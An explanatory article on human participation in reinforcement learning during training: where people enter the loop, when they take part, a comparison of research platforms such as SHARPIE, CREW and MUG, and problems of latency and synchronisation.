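# Human participation in reinforcement learning while the agent trains

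## The training loop and the points where a person can enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent tries something, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Engineers have used the method for video games, robot control and training chatbots. In the textbook version, only the agent and its surroundings take part. A person can also take part by scoring the agent, steering it, talking to it or playing alongside it while it trains, and so change what it learns.

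### The loop without a person

In a small maze, an agent searches a grid of cells for a treasure that it cannot see until it steps into the right cell. At each time step $t$, the agent occupies a state $S_t$ (its cell) and picks an action $A_t$ (up, down, left or right). The environment then returns a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. The reward is always a single number. In this maze, it is 1 for reaching the treasure, which ends the attempt, and 0 for every other move. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The environment's rule, $p(s'|s,a)$, gives the probability of landing in $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$. The agent has no access to that rule and can only try moves and see where it ends up.

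What the agent learns to increase is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define this discounted return as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a treasure ten moves away is worth $0.9^9$, about 0.39, and one twenty moves away about 0.14, so a shorter route has a higher return. Without discounting, every route that ends at the treasure would be worth exactly 1 and the agent would have no reason to hurry. Sutton and Barto make an exercise of this mistake: a robot in a maze that shows no improvement in escaping, because its designer rewarded only the escape.

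To choose well, the agent needs an estimate of how much return each move leads to. This is the action-value function $Q(s,a)$: the return to expect after taking $a$ in $s$ and carrying on from there. A small maze needs only a table of such values, while larger problems need a neural network. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, revises one entry after each step:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

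The bracketed term is the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

Suppose every entry starts at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Until the agent first reaches the treasure by chance, the term in brackets is always zero, so no entry changes. When the agent reaches the treasure, the value of its last move rises to 0.5. The next time it makes the move before that one, that move's value rises to 0.225. The positive values spread back towards the start one cell at a time.

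The agent also has to find the treasure in the first place. It usually explores with the ε-greedy method, taking the move with the highest estimate most of the time and a random move with a small probability ε. Early on, all estimates are equal, so the agent wanders. A random walker needs about 400 moves on average to reach the end of a straight corridor 20 moves long, and side passages increase that number.

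Many systems also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017) presents Q-learning with and without one. The plain version updates from the latest step only. With a buffer, the algorithm stores each step and updates from a batch of stored steps, so a single lucky walk to the treasure can be used in many updates. Because the policy keeps changing, the buffer fills with a mixture of behaviour from older policies, as *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

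Off-policy learning means learning from steps that some other policy chose, and most ways of using a person's actions depend on it. Q-learning is off-policy because, as *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, its learning targets can be computed without considering which policy produced the data, so it doesn't matter whether the agent or a person picked $A_t$. On-policy methods estimate the value of the policy that is actually making the decisions. Sarsa, the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning, replaces the maximum in the formula with the value of the move the agent makes next. If a person controls the agent for half the walk, Sarsa's estimates describe a mixture of the person's policy and the agent's, while Q-learning's still aim at the best available move. Sutton and Barto list learning from a human expert among the uses of off-policy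 methods, but note that these methods often have higher variance and converge more slowly. Q-learning's guarantee of reaching the right values also requires that every pair of state and action keep receiving updates. An expert's direct walks to the treasure don't meet this condition, because they include no dead ends and so provide no data about the value of entering one.

### Four places to enter

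*SHARPIE* (2026), a paper on software for experiments with people and learning agents, classifies human involvement by where it enters the training loop. People can exchange messages with the agent, select or override its actions, act in the environment themselves, or set the reward.

A message changes the state by adding to what the agent observes. If a participant types "try the north-east corner", the agent observes that sentence along with its cell, and it has to learn values for the combination. The treasure, the walls and the reward stay the same. The hint is useless until something connects the words to moves, and learning that connection from reward alone could take longer than searching the maze. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) write in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* that an agent could in theory treat advice as one more sensory input, but that it is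 more practical to program in the ability to use it. The agent can also send messages, for example to ask for help.

Overriding an action changes $A_t$. If the agent's policy picks left and the participant presses right, the agent goes right. The environment responds as usual, and the replay buffer stores the step with the participant's choice. If a treasure is twenty moves away, guiding the agent to it once puts all twenty useful steps into the buffer. Updating from them in reverse order with $\alpha = 1$ carries the value back to the starting cell in a single pass. For this kind of participation, *SHARPIE* reproduces DAgger, an algorithm that asks an expert what to do in the states the agent reaches.

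A person who acts as a second agent changes the transition rule $p$. For example, the maze might have a door that stays open only while a figure stands on a plate, and the participant might control a second figure. Whether the agent can walk through the door then depends on where the other figure is. The agent's estimate for that move partly reflects the participant's habits, and it becomes inaccurate if those habits change.

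A person can enter the loop most directly through the reward. The participant watches and presses a key when the agent seems to be getting closer to the goal, and this score enters the update as part of $R_{t+1}$, as in TAMER, a method for learning from a trainer's live scores. *SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) describes almost exactly this setup in its first use case, where an annotator adds a dense reward to a maze with a sparse one, so the agent can start learning before it reaches the treasure.

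A helpful person can also do damage most easily at this entry point. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding subgoals, because a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. In the maze, suppose the participant gives 0.2 each time the agent enters the right corridor, and the treasure is nine moves further on. Entering once and going straight to the treasure is worth $0.2 + 0.9^9$, about 0.59. Stepping in and out of the corridor forever, with 0.2 on every second move, is worth about 1.05, so an agent that learns these values correctly will keep stepping in and out. A participant who is still watching would probably notice and stop pressing the key, which is one argument for keeping them there.

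Advice about actions is safer in this respect. Taylor and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the optimal policy stays the same as long as the advice eventually stops. Which entry point helps most is less settled. They suggest that action advice may suit tasks with many possible actions, and that reward feedback may suit sparse-reward tasks where the person cannot make fast, low-level decisions. They present this as a question to test experimentally, and complain that in most studies, including their own, researchers show that a method helps without investigating where or why.

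*SHARPIE* notes that the four kinds often occur together. They also don't neatly cover every case. For example, a participant who redraws the maze between attempts changes $p$ without acting in the maze. The paper's summary calls the third kind "environment modification", but its definition covers only people who act as agents in the environment.

### When the person takes part

The same keypress can mean different things at different times. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent's life cycle into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and describes roles for people in all four. For human participation in training, the useful question is whether anything the person does affects an update, and how soon.

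In live participation, a person responds to the agent's current behavior while it is acting, mistakes included, and may see it change within the session. The first interactive training games, in the 2000s, worked this way. In MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a player taught a virtual cook to bake a cake by moving a slider between −1 and 1, and 17 of the 18 participants in a laboratory study succeeded. In NERO, first released in June 2005, players trained squads of virtual robots by building exercises for them, including mazes. *The NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Karpov and colleagues, 2006) reported more than 50,000 downloads. NERO's designers evolved the robots' neural networks instead of using Q-learning, replacing one poor performer every few ticks of the game clock. *Evolving Neural Network Agents in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) argued that players would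 not wait hours for a robot to adapt through Q-learning or tolerate the inexplicable moves that random exploration produces.

In periodic labelling, training runs on its own, and every so often a person judges recordings of the agent's recent behaviour. In the maze, a participant might watch two clips each evening and say which search was better. The participant doesn't have to respond in real time, but the judgments still apply to the current agent or a slightly earlier version of it.

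When people label data before training, their part is over by the time the agent starts. They may have recorded twenty walks to the treasure or ranked a set of clips, and the agent learns from this fixed collection. If it later gets stuck in a corner that none of the walks visited, no one is there to point this out. Chatbots are usually trained in a way close to this. Retzlaff and colleagues describe ChatGPT's training as first learning a model of reward from human feedback and then optimising the policy against that model. If developers collect fresh judgments on the new policy and repeat both steps, the process becomes periodic.

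Testing a finished agent is the case most often mistaken for the others, because it can look identical on the screen. A participant plays a browser game with a neural network and the software logs every keystroke, but the network does not change. *SHARPIE*'s own example of a person acting in the environment is such a test. It reproduces a 2019 study in which people played the cooking game Overcooked with partners that had already finished training. Test results may still affect the agent later. In the scheme of Retzlaff and colleagues, experts at the evaluation stage can send the agent back for more training or have the problem redefined. But that influence depends on a developer's decision, and the participant's actions never enter the buffer.

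### Why involve anyone

Reinforcement learning is appealing because the agent can practise by itself, without taking up a person's time. The most common reason to involve a person anyway is to speed up training. Taylor and colleagues cite OpenAI Five, which learned a video game from 180 years of simulated play per day, as a sign of how much experience agents need when they begin by acting at random. They contrast this with their own earlier experiment in simulated soccer, where three minutes of human guidance saved seven hours of agent training. That result comes from one task, and the guidance consisted of demonstrations, so it is better evidence for human help in general than for having a person present during training.

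Danger is another reason for a person to intervene. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with a grid with a cliff along one side, where each step earns a reward of −1 and a fall earns −100. With ε at 0.1, the agent moves at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, and its random moves keep sending it over. Sarsa takes its own random moves into account and learns a longer way round. Falls in a simulation do no damage, but a physical robot may need repairs, and paying a person to block its moves or take the controls may cost less.

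Retzlaff and colleagues consider human involvement particularly advantageous in tasks for which nobody can write down the reward. For example, it is easy to score whether an agent reaches the treasure in a maze, but harder to score whether it annoys the people there while searching. Often the right answer also differs from person to person. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues put a learning agent into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and let members reward or punish its actions. Over five months, the agent received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users and learned preferences of individual members.

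One objection to human guidance is that it may be wasted effort, and that researchers might do better to develop algorithms that improve directly as computing gets cheaper. Taylor and colleagues raise this objection themselves in a footnote citing a 2019 essay by Sutton, the textbook's co-author. They concede that developing such algorithms may be the better approach in the long run, but argue that human guidance can help agents solve difficult problems today, before those algorithms exist.

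That reply defends only the argument from speed, against which the objection is strong. Each generation of hardware makes seven hours of simulated soccer cheaper to run, but not three minutes of a person's attention. The objection is weaker when the agent practices in the physical world, since a faster computer does not make a robot arm fall more slowly or break less often. It barely applies when the person supplies the goal. With more computation, the agent would find the treasure sooner, but it could not learn which of two routes a particular user preferred unless that user had left some evidence of the preference.

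## Software platforms for training with participants

A person who scores or steers a learning agent needs software that shows them what the agent is doing and sends their input back into training. An agent and its environment can run together in one Python script when no participant is involved, but a study with participants also needs a web page, a connection to the training program, a consent form, usually a way to pay people, and a record of what each person did. Several groups have tried to build these parts so that other labs can reuse them.

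### One participant's path through a platform

Aydın and colleagues at three Dutch universities have documented the messages in the SHARPIE platform step by step. SHARPIE's *Architecture* divides the platform into a web page, a web server and a runner. The page displays the environment in the participant's browser and captures key presses or text. The web server delivers the page, passes messages in both directions and writes to the database. The runner is a separate Python program containing the environment and the agent. It communicates with everything else through the web server, so a lab can run it on any machine with enough computing power and start several runners to handle several sessions at once.

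The researcher sets up an experiment by filling in database entries. For the treasure maze, these would point to the files containing the maze and the agent's policy, list the keys the participant may press, and set the number of episodes, meaning complete attempts at the maze. SHARPIE's *Data Model* allows an agent to have a policy, a human controller or both, and a takeover requires both. Another setting determines whether the maze waits for the participant's input or advances at a fixed frame rate.

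Many labs find participants through Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online studies, or through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific requires a lab's software to open from a link without a login, record each participant's Prolific ID, send participants back to Prolific at the end, and collect nothing that identifies them personally. The researcher puts a placeholder for the ID in the study's link, and Prolific replaces it with each participant's own ID, according to Northwestern University's *Prolific Study URL and URL parameters*.

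When a participant follows such a link to score the maze agent, the web server shows a consent form and creates a participant entry, which can hold the outside ID, demographic details, and the times of consent and any later withdrawal. Nobody can edit or delete the consent text after that, so the lab can always show what people agreed to. SHARPIE also ties every participant to a user account, so a lab recruiting through Prolific would have to create these accounts automatically to spare participants a login.

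The runner keeps checking the server for work while no one is taking part. SHARPIE's *Web Server* describes two channels, one that assigns sessions to runners and one that carries observations, actions and rewards during a session. When our participant is ready, the runner loads the maze and the policy and sends the first picture. At every step, according to SHARPIE's *Runner*, the runner sends a picture, collects the participant's input and gets an action from the policy. It replaces that action if the participant has overridden it, applies any score the participant has given, and moves the maze forward by one step. It also updates the policy at set intervals.

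That last operation, updating the agent, makes SHARPIE a platform for training as well as testing. If the participant punishes the agent for entering a dead end, the agent may avoid it on the next attempt. The update runs in the same loop as the other operations, so a slow update delays the next picture.

The web server saves one record per step, with the state, actions, rewards, step number and time. Each record belongs to an episode, each episode to a session, and each session to an experiment and its participants, so a researcher can trace any reward to the people who were present and the consent form they accepted. The record has no dedicated field for who chose the action or which version of the policy was running. These details matter in a study of training because a participant's scores are hard to interpret without knowing what the agent could do at the time. A researcher who wants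 them has to add them to one of the free-form fields.

At the end, the server can redirect the participant to an address the researcher has chosen, such as a Prolific page that registers the study as complete. Payment may also depend on the stored data, in which case an error in the log can make someone's pay wrong. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) describes experiments in which Mechanical Turk workers who played a cooking game received $1.50 plus three cents for every dish delivered, up to another $1.50.

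It is unclear how much of this SHARPIE does for the researcher. Its 2026 paper lists seamless integration with crowdworker platforms as a contribution, but the Prolific section of SHARPIE's *Crowdworker Platforms* page contains only the notice "Under construction".

### Seven designs

HIPPO Gym, which Taylor and colleagues built for researchers who don't want to learn web programming, uses the same web page for every experiment. When the page connects, the server sends it a list of controls to display, such as arrow keys, a pause button, or "good" and "bad" buttons with a bar that shows how much feedback the participant has left to give. The study link sets the rest, including the project, the user's ID and the server's address. A researcher can therefore change what participants see without editing the page.

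HIPPO Gym can also start a new server in Amazon's cloud for each participant while they read the consent form or fill in a questionnaire. After the session, the server uploads its data to permanent storage and the system deletes the server. If the participant leaves early, the server is deleted after a timeout, so the lab pays only while someone is there. Using separate servers also compensates for the limited number of people each server can handle at once, a limitation Taylor and colleagues accepted in order to use Python and a simple text format for messages, which researchers already know. Because each participant has their own server, each trains a separate copy of the agent unless the researcher combines their data afterwards.

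In Cogment Verse, a platform from the company AI Redefined, researchers can add human participation to an ordinary training run by changing a setting. The project's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *cogment-verse*, include an agent that learns the board game Connect Four with a neural-network version of Q-learning. The agent trains without people by default, but one extra setting makes 5% of the training games playable in a browser. This suits Q-learning, which can learn from anyone's moves, and it lets a researcher vary the amount of human involvement without rewriting the experiment. Other examples train an agent to play Pong from a person's demonstrations or feedback.

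CrowdPlay instead collects large numbers of human demonstrations for agents that will train later. Gerstgrasser, Trivedi and Parkes, in *CrowdPlay*, designed it to work with any environment that has standard functions for starting an episode and advancing it by a step. The environment runs on a server, which streams images to the participant's browser. The platform can also reward participants during play for behaviour the researcher specifies. In one example from the Farama Foundation's *CrowdPlay Usage Scenarios*, researchers asked Atari players to keep their character on one side of the screen. Researchers can use the recordings to test whether an algorithm can imitate a particular style of play as well as achieve a high score.

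For more elaborate settings, *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) uses Unity, a commercial game engine. Participants run a client program that displays the game, while a host machine simulates it and trains the agent. Each person connects as a player, who controls a character, a viewer, who watches an agent and gives it feedback, or a server, who monitors the whole task without taking part. Viewers can press buttons for good and bad, or hover the mouse over a scale to give a continuous score at every step. They can also take control of the agent.

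CREW's other distinguishing feature is that it can record a participant's eye movements, pupil size, electrical brain activity (EEG) and heart signals (ECG). It synchronises these recordings across machines with the game and the feedback. At every time step, it can also save the policy's weights, the feedback received and the training error. A researcher could combine the participant and agent data to check whether a participant was looking at the agent when they scored it, and what the agent learned from that score. EEG and ECG require sensors on the participant's body, so they are of little use with people recruited online. The platform also runs a series of short cognitive tests, which its developers used in a study of 50 people.

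CREW and CrowdPlay both run the environment on a central machine, so every change in the game has to cross the network before the participant sees it. CrowdPlay sends finished pictures, while CREW sends the state of the game and the participant's client program draws it. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) reduces the delay by computing the result of each possible move in advance. If a maze offers four moves, the server computes the four pictures that could come next and sends them all to the browser. When the participant presses a key, the browser immediately shows the matching picture and sends the move to the server, which then computes the next four.

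NiceWebRL relies on JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing that can run many copies of an environment in parallel. The server uses it to compute the result of each action the participant could take, and can compute an artificial partner's move at the same time. This requires a lot of computation when there are many possible actions, and the server can't list every position of a joystick because the range is continuous. NiceWebRL supports at most two agents in an environment. It stores the state of the game after every interaction, so a participant who accidentally reloads the page can continue from the same point.

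Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG) can run the environment inside the participant's browser. McDonald and Gonzalez do this with Pyodide, a version of Python that works in browsers. When several people play together, each browser runs its own copy of the game, predicts the other players' moves, and corrects its copy when the actual moves arrive.

In Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG), a researcher assembles an experiment from scenes. MUG's *Scenes* lists four kinds: a start, an end, a static page for surveys or instructions, and a game. A component called the Stager puts the scenes in order and can randomly assign each participant to a condition. A simple study might have a welcome scene, three practice episodes, the main game, a questionnaire and a closing page. MUG saves each person's data in a separate file for each scene. It can also generate completion codes for recruitment sites and turn away people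 whose connection is too slow.

McDonald and Gonzalez pair MUG with CoGrid, a library for making grid-based environments that can run on either of two numerical libraries, JAX or NumPy. With JAX, 1,024 parallel copies of their cooking game ran at a combined 5.6 million steps per second on one graphics card. The NumPy version ran at about 450 steps per second, but it works in a browser. A researcher can train an agent with JAX and then let participants play the NumPy version, without writing the game twice.

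SHARPIE is designed to add as little as possible to existing software. Most reinforcement learning environments in Python follow Gymnasium, a standard set of functions for starting, advancing and displaying an environment. Aydın and colleagues provide wrappers that connect such an environment, and almost any learning algorithm, to the participant's page. SHARPIE doesn't limit the researcher to one game engine or numerical library, but it lacks NiceWebRL's precomputed pictures and MUG's option to run the game in the browser.

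### Which platforms let the agent learn

The entry points in the table are the four from the previous section: messages, actions, the environment and the reward. Demonstrations count as actions.

| Platform | Entry points | People and agents | Where the environment runs | Can the agent learn while the participant is present? | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPPO Gym | Actions, reward | One person, one agent | Server, optionally one per participant | Yes, with two example algorithms | Released by 2021; later reports of support problems |
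| Cogment Verse | Actions, environment, reward | Several agents | Researcher's machine | Yes, from demonstrations or feedback | No new code for over two years |
| CrowdPlay | Actions, environment | Several people and agents | Server | No, it collects data for later training | Deprecated in September 2025 |
| CREW | Actions, environment, reward | No fixed limit | Host machine running Unity | Yes, the host trains the agent during play | Released in 2024 |
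| SHARPIE | All four | Several people and agents | Runner, on any machine | Yes, at intervals set by the researcher | In active development |
| NiceWebRL | Messages, environment | At most two agents | Server, with next pictures stored in the browser | No live training described | Released in 2025 |
| CoGrid with MUG | Environment | Any number | Browser or server | Not in the browser; on a server, only with the researcher's own code | Paper in 2026, documentation online |

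For CREW and NiceWebRL the table gives only a year of release, which says little about whether anyone still fixes bugs.

The platforms with the most responsive games are the least suited to live training. Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG) comes without a training algorithm. The researcher trains a policy elsewhere and exports it to a fixed file, which runs in the participant's browser. Nothing the participant does changes that file, so in this mode they are testing a finished agent. In principle, a researcher could attach a learning algorithm when the game runs on a server, because MUG calls the researcher's code after every step. They would have to write the algorithm themselves and would lose the speed of running in the browser. NiceWebRL has a similar limitation. In the experiments that Carvalho and colleagues describe, people play alongside trained agents or get help from language models, and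 neither the agents nor the models learn from them during the session.

Many studies don't need an agent that learns during the experiment. A psychologist studying how people cooperate with an artificial partner may prefer one that stays the same for every participant. But the label "human-AI interaction platform" doesn't reliably show whether software can train an agent. SHARPIE's website offered four public demonstrations, and only the one for TAMER, the method of learning from live scores, involved learning.

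The comparison tables in the platform papers are not much help here. They probably describe the features accurately, but the developers chose which features to compare. In McDonald and Gonzalez's table, only MUG meets every criterion, and the criteria don't include learning during the session. Zhang and colleagues compare platforms on features that include recording physiological data, and only CREW has them all. They do distinguish live feedback from the approach of RLHF-Blender and Uni-RLHF, which show people stored behaviour while training continues.

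### What SHARPIE's four replications measure

To test how easily SHARPIE could accommodate existing methods, Aydın and colleagues rebuilt one study for each entry point and counted the lines of code needed to connect it to the platform and the configuration entries in the database. SayCan, in which a person types instructions for a robot, took 17 lines, the cooking game Overcooked took 29, and TAMER took 31. DAgger, which asks an expert for actions, took 65 lines, although the paper also gives 43 for the same implementation. Overcooked needed 6 database entries, and the other three needed 5 each.

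These are small numbers for work that often requires a lot of awkward programming. In TAMER, for example, the participant can press a key at any moment, but the training program moves forward in fixed steps, so someone has to write code that holds each key press until the next step can use it. SHARPIE already includes this code, along with code for displaying the environment and saving the data.

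The counts leave out comments and blank lines, which is normal, but they also leave out the environment's own logic and the code that trains the agent, which for TAMER is the learning algorithm. Aydın and colleagues excluded these because they wanted to measure only the effort of adding participants. Even for that purpose the numbers are hard to judge, because the paper doesn't give a count for the same study without SHARPIE. The platform's developers also wrote the code themselves, and a newcomer would need time to learn which 31 lines to write.

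In the DAgger case, which used the game Super Mario Bros., much of the code updated the game from an old version of the Gym library and translated the participant's button presses into the agent's actions. SHARPIE is designed for environments that already follow the current standard, so someone has to convert any that don't.

Aydın and colleagues also use "replication" in a narrow sense. They showed that the software could connect the right parts, but they didn't reproduce the original studies' findings with participants. They couldn't have used the original Overcooked agents unchanged, because those agents relied on code that was no longer supported. Only two of the four cases, DAgger and TAMER, involve an agent that learns from the participant. SayCan's robot carries out instructions with skills it already has, and the Overcooked partner has finished training.

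### Why labs keep building their own

Most labs still write their own software for each study. Aydın and colleagues say the field depends on custom tools for individual experiments, and McDonald and Gonzalez complain that researchers rebuild the same networking, interfaces and data collection from scratch. This is partly due to a difference in programming languages. Carvalho and colleagues point out that browsers run JavaScript and most machine learning code is in Python, so tools from psychology handle surveys and timing well but don't support a learning agent. Few machine learning researchers have much experience with human subjects, according to Taylor and colleagues, so a lab may not know what it needs until its first study is under way.

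A custom tool can also be the sensible choice. Suppose a lab wants to know whether participants give better scores when they can rewind the agent's last few seconds. HIPPO Gym's developers listed rewinding as a future feature, so the lab would have to learn how the platform works and then change its page, its server and the way it assigns scores to past steps. Writing a small program for one maze might take less time. The platforms are most useful for studies like those their developers had in mind, and research tends to move on to different ones.

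The same reasoning leads labs to publish new platforms when they could extend old ones. HIPPO Gym handled only one agent, CrowdPlay collected data for later use, and CREW's developers wanted physiological recordings. These gaps were real, but each new platform further divided a small group of users. Academic incentives probably add to this, since a lab can publish a paper about a new platform but not about years of fixing bugs in an existing one.

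CrowdPlay came with a large public dataset of Atari play and a detailed study of how to motivate participants. The Farama Foundation, which also maintains Gymnasium, later hosted the project. On 10 September 2025, CrowdPlay's developers announced that they would no longer update or support it, citing a lack of widespread use. Cogment Verse has had no such announcement, but Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, showed 63 open issues and a last code change more than two years old. SHARPIE is much younger, and its documentation describes it as under active development. In mid-2025, though, its code repository had only nine stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and nobody had made a public copy to modify.

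Low use makes a platform harder to maintain, because fewer people notice and repair what breaks. These platforms also break more easily than ordinary training libraries because they depend on browsers, cloud services and recruitment sites as well as Python. Cogment Verse's web application alone lists 1,235 software packages, including indirect dependencies. Taylor and colleagues host HIPPO Gym's standard page so that other labs don't have to, and they published the page's code in case their version became unavailable. They built the platform for OpenAI Gym, which Gymnasium has since replaced.

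SHARPIE and MUG rely on a widely used standard, which should reduce this problem because other people maintain the environments and algorithms. The participant's page, the server and the database still need maintenance.

When a platform stops working, studies of live training are harder to preserve than recordings. CrowdPlay's recordings can still train an agent because people made them before training began. In a live study, participants react to a particular agent as it changes, so their scores would have been different if the agent had learned at another speed or from another algorithm. To test a new algorithm in the same conditions, a researcher needs new participants and software that still runs.

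## Keeping the participant, the environment and the learner in step

A simulator can run much faster than a person can watch. When McDonald and Gonzalez timed their cooking game on a graphics card, a single copy advanced about 4,500 steps per second, while a participant needs a pace closer to 30. An hour of play at that pace produces 108,000 steps, which the simulator could run in 24 seconds at full speed. The network connection adds a delay between a key press and its result, and updates to the agent can hold up the next picture.

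### From key press to training step

SHARPIE's runner does everything in one loop, and the order of its operations affects what the agent learns. It sends out each picture before collecting the participant's input, so any key press it collects is a response to that picture or an earlier one. This suits an override, where the participant sees the maze agent facing a dead end and presses left, and the agent goes left from there. A score, however, is for a move the agent has already made. In the documented order, the runner applies the score just before it advances the maze, so the learner would receive it with the next move unless the researcher's own code shifts it back. At 30 steps per second, this is an error of at least 33 milliseconds (ms), on top of the time people need to react.

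A program can correct such errors only if it has a record of when events happened. SHARPIE's web server records each step when it forwards the picture, so the recorded time doesn't show when the picture appeared on the participant's screen. In NiceWebRL, Carvalho and colleagues have the browser record the time when it displays a picture and again when the participant responds. Both times come from the same clock, so the difference between them includes no network delay. In CREW, Zhang and colleagues use a learning algorithm that stores the start and end times of every step and matches each score to the steps shortly before it.

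The loop also has to run at a steady speed. Multi-User Gymnasium's *Server Mode* gives a simplified version of its server's loop: collect the actions, advance the game, send the result, then sleep for one frame, which is 33 ms at 30 frames per second. A loop written exactly this way would run too slowly. If the computation takes 10 ms, each frame lasts 43 ms and the participant sees 23 frames per second. *Main Loop*, from the documentation of GGRS, a programming library for networked games, describes a better method. The game adds up elapsed time and advances only when a frame is due, so the computation uses up part of the waiting time.

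At a fixed frame rate, some inputs will arrive too late for their frame. Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG) can then substitute a default action, usually doing nothing, or repeat the participant's last action. Its example game for two people, *Slime Volleyball*, repeats the last action so that a character keeps moving through a brief network problem. Substitution does little harm in a game, but in training it puts actions that no person chose into the replay buffer, and an agent that imitates the participant may learn pauses that were caused by network delays. The program should mark substituted actions so that the learner can skip them.

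### Updating without freezing the picture

If a single loop runs at 30 frames per second and each update of the agent takes 200 ms, the picture freezes for six frames at every update, while the participant may keep pressing keys. If the program then handles those presses one per step, the agent makes moves that the participant chose for an earlier position. If the program keeps only the latest press, it loses the others.

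CREW's version of TAMER keeps each pause short by making only small adjustments to its two networks. It adjusts both once when new feedback arrives, and once at fixed intervals using a batch of stored steps. A score can therefore affect the agent almost immediately, but the amount of computation that fits between pictures limits how much the agent learns.

Other systems run the actor and the learner as separate processes. The actor runs the policy in the environment and adds each step to a shared buffer. The learner draws batches from that buffer, updates its own copy of the policy, and periodically sends the new weights, the numbers that define the network, back to the actor. UniLab, a framework that trains agents in simulated physics, uses both arrangements. According to its *Runtime Model* documentation, it uses a single process for PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, and separate ones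 for off-policy algorithms and for APPO, a variant of PPO that allows this separation. HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms with human takeovers, also separates the actor and learner.

The separation keeps the picture moving, but the participant watches an outdated policy. If the learner makes 20 updates per second and the actor fetches new weights every 10 seconds, the agent on screen can be 200 updates behind. Off-policy algorithms can still use its steps, and on-policy ones can with a correction, but the participant has no similar correction for the delay. Someone who punishes the agent for entering a dead end may see it do so several more times before the new weights arrive, and may keep punishing a mistake that the learner has already fixed.

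Changing the weights in the middle of an episode can make the agent's behaviour shift abruptly while someone is trying to judge it. The actor can avoid this by waiting until the episode ends to load new weights. The wait is short in CREW's treasure hunt, where episodes last at most 15 seconds, but in a ten-minute episode the participant would spend the whole time teaching an agent that never seemed to respond.

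### When the environment runs on a distant server

Distance slows the loop down even when nothing is learning. If the server waits for the participant's browser to answer each picture before taking the next step, it can take at most one step per round trip. A round trip of 209 ms allows 1/0.209, or about 4.8 steps per second. Aydın and colleagues measured 4.59 when they simulated a worldwide connection to SHARPIE. They tested five network conditions, with a target of 30 frames per second:

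| Participant's location | Median round trip | Frames per second if each waits for one round trip | Frames per second measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same machine as the server | 20.3 ms | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Same local network | 20.1 ms | 49.7 | 33.1 |
| Same country | 26.9 ms | 37.2 | 26.8 |
| Same continent | 57.9 ms | 17.3 | 14.6 |
| Elsewhere in the world | 208.7 ms | 4.8 | 4.6 |

In all five conditions, the average frame took 9 to 11 ms longer than the median round trip. This is consistent with a loop that waits for each answer and then does a roughly fixed amount of work. Some of the delay comes from outside the network, since the round trip took 20 ms even on a single machine, where the simulated network delay was less than 0.1 ms.

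In the paper's summary, Aydın and colleagues call interaction across long distances seamless, with a delay of no more than 0.21 seconds. That may be true for a maze where the participant makes one move at a time, but fewer than five frames per second is too slow for a game that depends on reflexes. In their discussion, they more cautiously recommend long-distance use for tasks with weaker real-time demands. They also expect at least 26 frames per second for participants recruited online, which holds only if those participants are in the same country as the server.

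In server mode, Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG) keeps up its frame rate by running at a fixed pace and using whatever input has arrived, without waiting for more. With a delay of 209 ms, the participant sees a smooth 30 frames per second, but each key press takes effect about six frames after the one that prompted it, even before counting reaction time. The server therefore records the press alongside a position the participant hadn't yet seen. To match each press with what the participant saw, the browser has to send the number of the frame on screen with every press. MUG's documentation gives 100 to more than 500 ms as typical for international connections, so the lag can be much longer.

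NiceWebRL's method of sending every possible next picture in advance hides the delay from a participant who pauses between moves, but it doesn't remove the limit on speed. After each press, the browser needs a new set of pictures from the server, which takes a full round trip. With a 209 ms round trip, someone holding down an arrow key would get fewer than five moves per second. Preparing two moves ahead would help, but in a maze with four possible moves the server would have to compute 16 pictures for the second move alone.

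Aydın and colleagues also tested SHARPIE with simulated participants sharing one environment. The frame rate was 32.5 with one participant, 33.1 with 10, 29.7 with 50, 23.0 with 100 and 10.6 with 250. They describe performance as nominal up to 100 participants, although by then the frame rate had dropped to 71% of the single-participant rate and the median round trip had risen from 20 to 28 ms. With 50 participants, one message in 20 already took longer than 59 ms, compared with 23 ms for a single participant. Most studies will not reach these numbers, because few put 50 people in the same environment, and a lab running many separate sessions can spread them over several servers.

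SHARPIE ran at about the same speed with 250 agents (33.1 frames per second) as with one (32.3). However, these agents chose their moves at random, which takes almost no computation, so the test is weak evidence of how fast SHARPIE would run with 250 neural networks.

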